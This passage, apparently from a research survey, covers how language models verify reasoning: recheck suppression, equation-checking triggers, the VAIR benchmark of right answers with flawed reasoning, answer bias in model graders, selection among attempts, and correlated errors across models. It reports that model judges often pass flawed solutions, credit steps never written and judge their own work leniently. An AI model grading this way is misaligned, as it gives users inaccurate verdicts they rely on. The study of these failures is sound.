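That check was almost certain to pass because it assumed what it needed to test, but the reasoning did contain an error. The two triangles share the angle at A only if D lies on the line from A through C, and in that case A, D and C don't form a triangle. Yet the same passage goes on to use triangle ADC.

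A model can write "let me verify" without checking anything, since the phrase is often followed by agreement in its training text. The check is useful only if the lines that follow use something the original step didn't, such as a substitution, a different method or another condition from the question. Even a long check may add little. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that full written reasoning often ends at the same wrong answer the model gives with no reasoning.

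Still, the rechecks help somewhat. Long and colleagues tried suppressing them: whenever a recheck began, they inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. Suppressing every recheck shortened the traces by 11% to 13% and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in the three models tested.

They also tried suppressing only the rechecks that seemed pointless. They collected 10,000 earlier rechecks. When a new one began, they looked up the 30 most similar and suppressed the new one if more than 80% of those had found nothing. This shortened traces by about 8% to 9%, and average accuracy rose or fell by less than a point. About 30% of the collected rechecks had found or corrected an error, far more than the 5% to 15% in the earlier count, so how often rechecking finds an error depends on the problems and on how one collects the checks.

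### When to trigger a check

A developer can make the model reconsider after every step, when it expresses doubt, or when a cheap outside test fails. Theron's results allow a rough comparison of the first two. Suppose that flagging a real error raises the chance of a right answer by *g*, and flagging a sound step lowers it by *l*. Flags then help on balance only if the share of them that hit real errors is greater than

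l / (g + l)

For Llama, the low tag raised the score by 10.2 points when it followed an error and lowered it by 13.0 points when it followed a sound step. At least 56% of flags must therefore be right for the tag not to lower the score overall. This threshold was 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral.

In a six-step solution with one wrong step, flagging every step would be right 17% of the time, which is too low for any of the four models. Flagging only the steps where Llama's own confidence dropped by ten points or more would be right about 30% of the time, since such drops came at 8.7% of errors and 4.1% of comparable correct steps. That is still too low, and these flags would miss more than nine in ten errors. A reasoning model's doubts may be more reliable, but someone would have to measure that before relying on them.

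Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, use the third trigger. While the model writes, a program picks out each completed equation and evaluates both sides numerically, using sample values for any variables. Each test takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and doesn't interrupt the model. If the two sides differ, the program deletes everything after the faulty line and adds a remark such as "Wait, the line above is not correct", with the two conflicting values. The model then continues from there. The program does this at most three times per problem.

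On 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B, and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The models wrote only 6% to 7% more tokens. Accuracy improved only on answers in which the program found a fault, by 6 to 10 points.

Here the program detects and locates the error, and the model only has to repair it. The test found a fault in 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without it, depending on the model, and 21% to 51% of those were corrected after the intervention. This is the best of the three triggers for work with many explicit calculations, because the test doesn't make the same errors as the model and adds almost no computation when it finds no fault. It can be used alongside the model's own rechecks, which still catch some errors that don't appear in any equation.

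But the program tests each equation by itself, so it can't detect a misread question, a bad strategy or a missing case, and it ignores the assumptions of a branch. For example, in the case x ≥ 2, a solver may correctly write |x − 2| = x − 2. If the program tries x = 0, it gets 2 on the left and −2 on the right and reports an error. A better program could test only values that the branch allows, if the solver stated the assumption where the program could read it.

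## Whether a check reads the reasoning or only the answer

A program that evaluates equations has to test the lines of a solution because it doesn't have the answer to the problem. A model checking a finished solution can avoid testing the steps by solving the problem itself and passing the solution if the two answers match. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this shortcut among the known biases of model judges, as "fallacy oversight".

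Comparing answers is a reasonable way to check an answer if the checker can solve the problem, but it doesn't check the reasoning. For the earlier equation |x − 2| = 2x + 1, a solver might write only that for x < 2 the equation becomes 2 − x = 2x + 1, so x = 1/3 is the only root. The answer is right, but the solver never looked at x ≥ 2 and so hasn't ruled out a root there. A checker that solves the equation and compares answers also gets 1/3, so it doesn't detect the missing case.

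### Right answers with planted flaws

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested for this shortcut with solutions that have right answers but broken reasoning. They call the collection VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". Starting from school and competition problems with sound solutions, they made 1,001 flawed versions, split about evenly between four kinds:

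- Missing premise: they deleted a fact from the question, so that nobody could solve it, but left the solution using that fact.
- Shuffled steps: they put the lines of the solution in random order.
- Missing step: they removed an essential step.
- Circular argument: they had Gemini 3 Flash write a solution that asserts the right answer in grand language without deriving it.

VAIR is accompanied by two control sets of 861 solutions each. One has sound reasoning and right answers, and the other has flawed reasoning and wrong answers. A checker that looks only at the answer gets the right verdict on both sets but fails on VAIR.

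Nine reasoning models, from OpenAI's o1 to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, solved the problems and graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with only a 3 counting as a pass. Their instructions were to grade strictly on the reasoning, and included six worked examples.

All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems, passed at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and rejected at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. On VAIR, where flawed solutions reach right answers, o1 caught 25.2% of the flawed solutions, GPT-5 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83.4%. A developer who tested GPT-5 only on solutions with wrong answers would conclude that it catches nearly every flaw, although it missed about half of the flawed solutions with right answers.

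Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the solutions with wrong answers, so the graders might have recognised them by their style. Sun and colleagues had Gemini write 240 more in the style of the original solutions, and the five models they retested still caught between 89% and 99.6% of these.

The same study tested 195 people, who solved 80.8% of their problems and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers. The gap between those rates was about six points, compared with more than 40 for GPT-5. The people worked only on school-level problems, while the models also had competition problems, which they graded less well. People also rejected 17% of the sound solutions, more than any of the models did. So the results don't show that people are better graders than GPT-5 by the full 23 points. But neither difference explains why the models graded so much worse when the answer was right.

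### Which flaws the models missed

The nine models caught most of the circular arguments, but many struggled with shuffled steps and all did poorly on missing steps. The table shows the share of flaws caught by three open-weight models, which Sun and colleagues tested separately to examine their internals.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 94% | 88% | 100% |
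| Missing premise | 68% | 63% | 73% |
| Missing step | 41% | 14% | 38% |
| Shuffled steps | 23% | 17% | 50% |

Some of these misses are debatable. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then states that he rode 25 miles between the stops, leaving out 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the gap, assumed that the student had done the subtraction "internally", and gave full marks. Many teachers would do the same, and the people in the study caught missing steps only about half the time. The grading instructions mentioned logical leaps, but none of the six examples showed a missing step.

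A high score for shuffled steps is harder to excuse, because a shuffled solution in one of the examples got 1 out of 3. GPT-5.4 recalculated every value in a scrambled solution and called the order "not ideal", but gave it a 3 instead of applying the standard it was given. The order may not matter much in a short calculation where every value is right, but it matters more in an argument by cases, where moving a line can take it out of the case whose assumption it needs.

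The clearest failures involve missing premises, where a solution relies on a number found nowhere in the question and so is wrong by any standard. But comparing answers doesn't explain these failures well, because the checker can't solve the question either, unless it takes the number from the solution or has memorized the original problem.

### Evidence that the answer sways the verdict

Sun and colleagues argue that the models have an "answer confirmation bias", meaning that a model judges the reasoning too leniently once it has recognised the right answer. They looked for this bias in the models' written evaluations and hidden states.

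Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, labelled the written evaluations, or summaries of them where the developer doesn't release the full text. The graders often solved the problem first, then overlooked the flaw or made excuses for it. They mostly stopped making excuses when the answer was wrong. In one problem, a collection of 60 cars and trucks had twice as many cars as trucks. A circular solution cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to assert that there were 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting the student with the equation t + 2t = 60, which the student never wrote.

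These labels are only a rough guide. People who labelled 100 of the evaluations agreed with Haiku about three-quarters of the time. They judged that the grader had first solved the problem itself in 38 cases and had gone through the steps in the other 62. Many of the graders' mistakes may therefore have come from reading the steps too generously rather than skipping them.

The researchers used a probe to predict whether the reasoning was sound, whereas other studies had trained similar probes to predict whether an answer was right. The probe's input was the model's hidden state at the end of the solution, before the model had written any of its evaluation.

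The researchers trained a probe on sound solutions that the model had passed and flawed ones that it had rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on new examples of these two kinds, but it was right less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had passed. The researchers also trained similar probes at intervals through the written evaluation. For these wrongly passed solutions, the estimated chance of being sound rose from about 50% early on to above 80% just before the verdict.

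Sun and colleagues conclude that the right answer overrides the model's representation of the flaw. But the probes were trained only on examples where the model's verdict was correct, so they could have learned to predict the verdict instead of whether the reasoning was sound. Such a probe would be wrong about every flaw the model missed, and its estimate of soundness would rise as the model moved towards passing the reasoning.

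Training a probe on the missed flaws as well avoids this problem, but the results are hard to reconcile with each other. For GPT-oss-20B, such a probe did little better than chance on the missed flaws overall. In the breakdown by type of flaw, however, a probe trained on all three groups detected 84% of the shuffled solutions, while the model itself rejected only 23%. The model may represent the disorder internally without treating it as a flaw.

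The most direct experiment used patching, which means copying hidden states from one run of a model into another to see what a result depends on. It had three steps:

1. Take a flawed solution that the model passed and add 1 to its answer, so that 20 becomes 21.
2. Run the model on the altered text and save its hidden states at the answer.
3. Run the model on the original text, but replace its hidden states at the answer with the saved ones.

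The rest of the text stays the same, so any systematic change in the verdicts must come from the answer. Replacing the hidden states in every layer changed the verdict from correct to incorrect in 52% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 56% for GPT-oss-20B, 81% for Qwen3-0.6B and 86% for Qwen3-235B.

This shows that the verdicts depend on the answer, but not that the right answer had hidden the flaw. The new answer is wrong, so any competent grader should reject it, including one that had passed the original because it considered shuffled steps harmless. In one case, GPT-oss-20B had passed a circular solution to an algebra problem. After patching, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, a mistake which the patch had introduced.

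To separate bias from leniency, a test would have to hide the answer instead of changing it, because the checker would then have neither a right answer to confirm nor a newly introduced mistake to find.

### Hard problems and the model's own solutions

The models in the VAIR experiment could solve nearly all the problems, and they graded solutions they had not written. When a model checks its own solution to a hard problem, it may not have the right answer to compare against, and it may repeat its original mistake if it tries the problem again.

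Suppose a model gets the right answer to a problem in 30% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 50%, with the remaining 20% scattered among other wrong answers. If it checks a solution by solving the problem again from scratch and comparing answers, it will pass 30% of the right solutions and 50% of those with the common wrong answer. Ignoring rare matches among the scattered answers, a solution that passes has a 26% chance of being right, down from 30% before the check.

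Zhou and colleagues found that checkers tend to write their own solution for comparison. On hard problems, 39.1% of false rejections contained a mistake in the checker's own solution. A checker can also accept a wrong answer because it arrives at the same one. In an example from *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a checker that had not been trained for the task calculated 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 54, noted that this matched the student's result, and declared the wrong answer correct.

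Models also judge their own work leniently. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), small models checked their own solutions to mathematics problems and called the reasoning sound about ten times as often as a stronger independent model did. They may have approved the reasoning because they agreed with the answer, or they may have repeated a mistake when checking the steps.

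Pandit and colleagues report a more encouraging result for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. When these models checked their own solutions to hard, open-ended problems, they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. The two shares would be equal if a checker passed every step, so the models must have caught more wrong steps than they rejected right ones. Open-ended problems may also make the shortcut harder to use, because they often have no short answer to match.

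The percentages from the VAIR experiment therefore don't apply to hard problems. On these problems, a checker may still base its verdict on its own answer, and that risk is greater when the answer is less likely to be right.

### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Models sometimes make errors in their reasoning but still reach the right answer, even when no one has planted a flaw. In *ProcessBench*, human experts checked solutions with right answers and found errors in 3.5% of those to the school problems in GSM8K and 18.8% of those to MATH problems. The rates were higher for two harder sets of competition problems, at 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models of 2024.

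Advani (2026) reports much higher figures in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, between 50% and 69% of right answers had flawed reasoning. In one example, a model calculated 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and wrote the correct answer, 12, although 80 × 0.2 is 16. On GSM8K the average was 55%, about 16 times the experts' figure for the same collection. Advani used language models as judges and counted a solution as flawed if its average step score was below 0.8, so one half-right step in a two-step solution was enough. The different models may explain some of the gap, but the 55% is probably too high.

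Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted these failures into six types in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. Some were lucky oversights, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. Others were coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In a "miracle step", the right expression appears without any derivation.

Memory may explain many of the miracle steps. When the researchers made the same small model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers in 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types.

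In one of their examples, the model had to find every pair of functions f and g that satisfies an equation, which requires ruling out all other pairs. The model tried two simple pairs, which failed, and then proposed f(n) = n and g(n) = 1 without explaining where they came from. It tested this pair only at n = 1. To show that there was no other solution, it substituted the same pair into the general equation, made an algebra mistake, found that the equation failed, and concluded that the pair was the only solution. The final answer is right, so a checker that compared only answers would pass it. But the argument never considers any other pair, and if its algebra were correct, the proposed pair would not be a solution.

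Stronger models make such mistakes less often. Mang and colleagues gave four leading models of 2025 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through bad reasoning. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. These rates are not typical, because the questions were chosen to elicit bad reasoning. Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that the gap between right answers and right reasoning is smaller in the best and largest models.

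Checkers often miss these natural flaws as well as artificial ones such as shuffled lines. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) tested process reward models on the *ProcessBench* solutions with right answers but wrong steps. Every open model caught fewer than half of these solutions, except for two that the researchers had trained themselves.

### A planted-flaw test

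Anyone who relies on a checker can run a version of the VAIR experiment that hides the answer instead of changing it.

1. Collect about 100 solutions with right answers and sound reasoning, from the kind of problem that matters, and have a person confirm them. The generator's own solutions are best.
2. Make a flawed copy of each without changing its answer. The flaws should be ones that would matter in practice. For non-linear reasoning, one could delete a case that contributes no solutions, use a result outside its branch, or replace the proof that no other answer exists with a bare assertion. Deleting the case x ≥ 2 from the solution of |x − 2| = 2x + 1 is a flaw of this kind.
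3. Make a second version of every solution, sound and flawed, with the answer hidden. It has to go from the working as well as the last line, including equivalent forms such as 2/6 for 1/3. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) had GPT-4o do this, replacing each mention with a mask but leaving restatements of the question alone.
4. Give each version to the checker in a fresh conversation, with the same instructions. Explain that the masks are deliberate, and ask it to name the first flaw and where it occurs.
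5. Count a flaw as caught only if the checker names the one that was planted. For the sound solutions, count how many it fails.

Suppose the checker catches 50 of 100 flaws when it can see the answer and 75 when it can't. If it rejects about 5 of the 100 sound solutions either way, seeing the answer probably made it miss flaws. If it rejects 5 sound solutions with the answer visible and 30 with it hidden, hiding the answer may just have made it more likely to reject any solution. If it catches 50 flaws in both conditions, the visible answer isn't the main problem, and the checker either doesn't detect the other flaws or doesn't treat them as important. Its written comments should help show which.

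The difference has to be larger than chance would produce. The checker reviews each flawed solution both with the answer hidden and with it visible, so only solutions with different results in the two conditions count. If the checker caught 30 flaws only with the answer hidden and 5 only with it visible, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than once in 10,000 tests.

Hiding the answer stops the checker from comparing it with its own, but the checker can still solve the problem and assume that the hidden answer is the same. The test can show whether seeing the answer affects the verdict, but because its errors are planted, it can't measure the checker's error rates in normal use.

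*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) tests the reasoning without planting any flaws. A program turns the model's calculations into a formula, changes one number in the question and works out what the formula now gives. It compares the result with the model's answer to the changed question. In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs, Janet eats 3 and bakes with 4, and she sells the rest at $2 each. The model calculated 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 41 × 2 = 82. Every equation is true, but the right answer is $18. With the price changed to $5, the same formula gives $205, but the model answered $450, so it wasn't consistently using the method it had written down.

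The original answer can't help a solution pass this test. Hegde tried it on LLaMA-2-7B, an old and weak model, and could apply it to 847 questions. Of the solutions that passed, 60.6% were right, compared with 31.6% of all solutions tested. But the test also rejected 45.5% of the correct solutions, so a failure is a reason to examine the reasoning more closely but doesn't prove it wrong.

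## Repeating the check, choosing among attempts and using a second model

Rejecting a solution doesn't supply a better one, so developers often have a model solve the same problem several times, rate its attempts and choose the one with the highest rating. The ratings can be inaccurate as long as a right solution scores higher than the wrong ones.

### The selection gap

The selection gap is the difference between how often at least one attempt is right and how often the model picks a right one. It is the most that accuracy could improve through better selection alone.

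Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), measured the gap on 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini had a right answer among its eight attempts on 54.7% of them but chose one on only 41.9%, a gap of 12.8 points. By Jain's account, the model recovered 36% of what a perfect choice would have gained over a single try. If a single try succeeds *b*% of the time, then

(41.9 − b) / (54.7 − b) = 0.36

and *b* is about 34.7. Choosing among eight attempts therefore added about 7 points, when a perfect choice would have added 20.

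Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. The better solver had the larger gap, and Jain concludes that the gap widens with ability. Two models are too few to show a trend, and a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean worse choices, because the gap also depends on how often the attempts include a right answer. The study is also so small that the 12.8 points amount to 11 problems.

More attempts can widen the gap between the success rate a model achieves by choosing among its attempts and the best rate possible from them. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B wrote programs for contest problems. As the number of attempts rose from 8 to 128, its choices improved modestly, but the gap grew from about 5 points to 11. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, chose among eight attempts at command-line tasks, and its success rate levelled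 off about 9 points below the best possible.

Choosing among attempts can lower accuracy when there is little to gain. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) describes a test on hard science questions in which a perfect choice would have improved on the first attempt in only 18 of 594 cases. In that test, a language model choosing among the attempts got 5 of those 18 right, but replaced a correct first attempt with a wrong one 15 times.

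### Counting the answers

Majority voting takes the most common final answer and needs no checking. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that, as the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right. Voting therefore removes occasional slips, but when the model's most common answer is wrong, it accepts that answer and rejects any correct attempts.

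Buvanesh and colleagues give an example from HMMT, a school mathematics competition. The positive numbers x, y and z satisfy

- x^(log₂(yz)) = 2⁸ · 3⁴
- y^(log₂(zx)) = 2⁹ · 3⁶
- z^(log₂(xy)) = 2⁵ · 3¹⁰

and the question asks for the smallest possible value of xyz. Write a, b and c for the base-2 logarithms of x, y and z. Taking logarithms turns the left sides into a(b + c), b(c + a) and c(a + b). Reversing the signs of a, b and c leaves these products unchanged, so the solutions come in pairs. One solution gives xyz = 576 and its partner gives 1/576, which is the right answer.

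GPT-OSS-20B reached the correct answer, 1/576, in 45 of its 128 attempts, but 67 attempts gave the same wrong answer, 576. The faulty reasoning assumed that x, y and z were all greater than 1, which rules out negative logarithms. As with the omitted interval in |x − 2| + |x| = 4, the answer can be wrong even when the algebra is correct, because a case is missing.

Weighting each vote by the model's confidence would help if the model were less confident in its wrong solutions, but here it wasn't. When GPT-OSS-20B rated one of the wrong solutions by itself 20 times, it gave 10 out of 10 on 19 of them. If nearly every solution gets the top score, a weighted vote gives almost the same results as a plain one, including the false acceptances and false rejections.

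*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares selecting an answer by the model's own confidence with majority voting on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. On puzzles where 32 attempts included both right and wrong answers, selecting by confidence was right 75.7% of the time and majority voting 75.3%.

### Comparing solutions in pairs

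Models that rate solutions one at a time often give top marks to almost all of them. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a programming problem on which Qwen3-4B gave full marks (10 out of 10) to 12 of its 16 attempts, though only four were right.

Their alternative is to show the model two solutions together and have it rate both from 1 to 10. A comparison counts for more when the ratings, r₁ and r₂, are further apart:

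w = max(|r₁ − r₂| / 9, τ)

Here τ is a small minimum weight, so near-ties still count a little. A solution's score is its weighted share of wins, with a tie worth half a win. If a solution wins one comparison 9 to 2 and loses another 5 to 6, the weights are 7/9 and 1/9, and its score is 0.875.

Comparing every pair among 16 solutions would take 120 calls, but Singh and colleagues make at most 48. They compare each solution with a few others, then use the remaining calls on pairs with similar scores, as in a Swiss chess tournament.

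Given 16 attempts at each CodeContests programming problem, GPT-OSS-20B chose a correct program 73.3% of the time when it compared programs in pairs and 66.1% when it rated them one at a time. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes for each issue. The first fix worked 26.3% of the time, the fix with the highest individual rating 28.3%, and the winner of a pairwise tournament 33.3%. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) also reports that pairwise self-checking does best on harder problems, while majority voting still does well on AIME, where accuracy is already high.

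The tournament may be unnecessary. Buvanesh and colleagues repeatedly shuffled solutions into random groups of four and had the model rate the solutions in each group together. On mathematics and puzzles, this method's peak accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than that of either the tournament or rating each solution alone, whichever did better. On programs, all three methods did about equally well. Singh and colleagues had found their tournament 3.8 points better than random pairing on one set of programs, so it is still unclear how best to match solutions.

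Random groups did expose the missing case in the logarithm problem. The wrong solution had scored 10 out of 10 by itself, but it scored 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 groups. In one of these groups, another solution answered 1/576. The model compared the two answers, noted that the question required only that the numbers be positive, and confirmed that the negative logarithms satisfied the equations. Comparison can reveal a missing case when another attempt includes it, but if every attempt leaves the case out, the model has no conflicting answer to investigate.

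Ranking also always selects a solution, even if all 16 attempts are wrong. Comparing solutions reduces false acceptances when one of the attempts is correct, although ranking a wrong solution above a correct one is in effect a false rejection. A user who needs to know whether the selected solution is correct still needs a check that can reject it.

### Rejecting a solution if any check finds a fault

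A developer can also run several checks on one solution and combine the verdicts. A majority vote works badly if most checks miss the fault. If each check has an independent 30% chance of detecting it, a majority of five checks will detect it only 16% of the time, but at least one will detect it 83% of the time.

In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore reject a proof if any check finds a fault. This lowers false acceptance but raises false rejection, because each added check can reject more sound proofs, as in the earlier example of eight checks. Adding checks also does not correct mistakes that every check makes.

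The researchers tested three versions:

- The simple version repeats the same check of the whole proof.
- The vertical version divides the proof into short passages and has the model examine each one closely.
- The progressive version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as a check finds a fault.

The progressive version needs at most seven checks for three rounds. It is meant to reduce the compute used by systems such as DeepSeekMath-V2, which runs 64 independent checks on each proof.

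A single check by GPT-5-mini on 1,000 human-graded olympiad proofs passed 91.7% of the correct proofs and about 34% of the wrong ones (calculated from the published scores). The three-round progressive version passed 85.0% of the correct proofs and 18.4% of the wrong ones. A pass from the progressive version therefore multiplied the odds that a proof was correct by 4.6, compared with 2.7 for a single check. In a separate test on 300 of the proofs, majority voting hardly changed the results, however many checks it used.

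Some of the apparent false rejections were grading mistakes. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that had been graded as correct but that GPT-5-mini had rejected. The model had found a serious error that the graders missed in 10 of them and a minor one in 6, and its objections to the other 4 were baseless. For the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless, so rejecting on any objection is much riskier with a weak checker. The researchers didn't review the wrong proofs that the models had passed, so the corrections could only make the method look better.

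They also had Gemini 3 Pro Preview solve the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, revising its proofs in response to the checks. It scored 13 out of 42 without checks, 17 with 12 checks of the whole proof, and 22 with progressive checks. The progressive checks used about a quarter fewer tokens than the 12 whole-proof checks. Much of the improvement came from one problem, where the score rose from 0 to 7, while the score on another fell from 6 to 4. With so few problems, the methods could easily rank differently on another set of problems.

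### Errors that repetition doesn't remove

Buvanesh and colleagues estimated how much ranking error would remain if a model rated its solutions over and over. Take a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, and let *p* be the chance that the model's average ratings fail to put the right one ahead. This chance can be written as

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The variance, p(1 − p), is large when the order changes from one run to the next. The squared bias, p², is large when the model makes the same mistake every time.

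Averaging more ratings pushes *p* towards 0 if the model tends to rate the right solution higher, and towards 1 if it tends to rate the wrong one higher. The variance disappears in both cases, but in the second, more ratings make the model more likely to choose the wrong solution.

After 20 rounds of group ratings, squared bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, depending on the model and the problems. The researchers extrapolate that it would make up 91% to 99% after unlimited rounds. When the models chose among 128 attempts, their accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below the best possible.

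### When a second model helps

A second model can remove some of this bias if it is better at judging the solutions or makes different mistakes. In Jain's experiment, a stronger checker from another family raised the share of problems where a correct solution was chosen by 3.5 percentage points, while a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. The experiment had 86 problems, so these changes amount to a gain of three problems and a loss of two, which is weak evidence by itself.

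Buvanesh and colleagues provide better evidence. They had Qwen3.5-4B solve problems and other models rate its solutions. When the more capable GPT-OSS-20B judged the solutions, the share of correct choices rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT problems and from 57.0% to 71.6% on programs. Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model from the same family as the generator, also chose better than the generator did, so a checker doesn't have to come from another family to help.

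The checker's model family still matters. In tests by Lu and colleagues on nine sets of problems, verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from another model family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong solutions. Better solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

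Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from a separate self-check, perhaps because they had already caught the errors they could while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek ones, compared with 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates ability from difference. If two checkers pass shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both pass is

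p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two checkers each pass 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would pass 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both pass 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that figure only to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and improving each checker so that it passes 15% of false claims reduces it to 6.8%.

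Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations within and across model families, using probes on the hidden states of 15 open-weight models. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The models were judging short statements, not each other's solutions, but the results are a reason not to choose a checker only because another company made it.

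A weaker checker can still be useful if it makes different mistakes, as when GPT-3.5 slightly improved GPT-4's results on school problems. Gemma-4-E4B was about as biased as Qwen3.5-4B when ranking Qwen's programs, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs. Gemma alone was right on 7.7% of all pairs and Qwen alone on 6.2%. Using both models would help someone who could tell which one was right when they disagreed, but the disagreement alone doesn't show this.

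### How often different models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

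Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this, because accurate models would give the same correct answer and have it marked wrong.

Such agreement limits what a panel can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Kohli's panel of nine judges never beat its best member by more than 0.2 points on any of three sets of language questions, and on one set it trailed by 6.5 points.

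*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems from MATH-500, and all 67 failed on the same 17. Any method that picks one of the models' answers could therefore score at most 94.8% on the full set. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the best single model unless something indicated which one to trust on each question.

Combining answers from several models is still better than repeating one model. On estimation problems, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that errors correlate at 0.59 between answers from different small models and at 0.91 between answers from the same model. At those correlations, 30 answers from different models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent answers, and 30 from the same model to about 1.1.

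### Whether models favour their own work

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output too highly. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged answers to medical questions ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. The effect shrank slightly when the judges could see which model had written each answer, whereas a bias toward the model's own name would be expected to increase it.

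A judge may prefer its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with an equally bad answer from another model, so any remaining preference for the worse answer couldn't be due to the judge having written it.

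On reading questions, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, 7.6 points less often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Gemma-2-9B did favour itself on open-ended requests, choosing its own worse answers 43.5% of the time, 22.9 points more often than comparable answers by other models. When the researchers repeated earlier experiments, poor judgement explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference they measured, and only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

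*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) likewise reports that judges wrongly favour their own answers mainly on problems they fail to solve, and that they do so less when they reason at length before giving a verdict. Using a different model of similar ability as the judge removes any preference due to authorship, but that model may be just as likely to miss the answer's errors.

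## Training a model to verify its own work

A developer can try to train a model to check its own work better by rewarding it for correct verdicts, instead of relying on a second model. Most training of reasoning models on mathematics rewards only the final answer, which a program compares with a key. A flawed argument that happens to reach the right answer earns the same reward as a sound one, whether or not the model can tell them apart.

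### Training to solve and training to check

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* compares training models to solve problems with training them to verify their own solutions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy of each model for right answers. Another copy also wrote solutions, but they rewarded it only for correctly judging whether those solutions were right. They checked its judgments against the answer key and included equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each batch, so a model couldn't do well by approving every solution.

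The table gives each model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions, and its average score when solving problems from six test sets.

| Model | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to check | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
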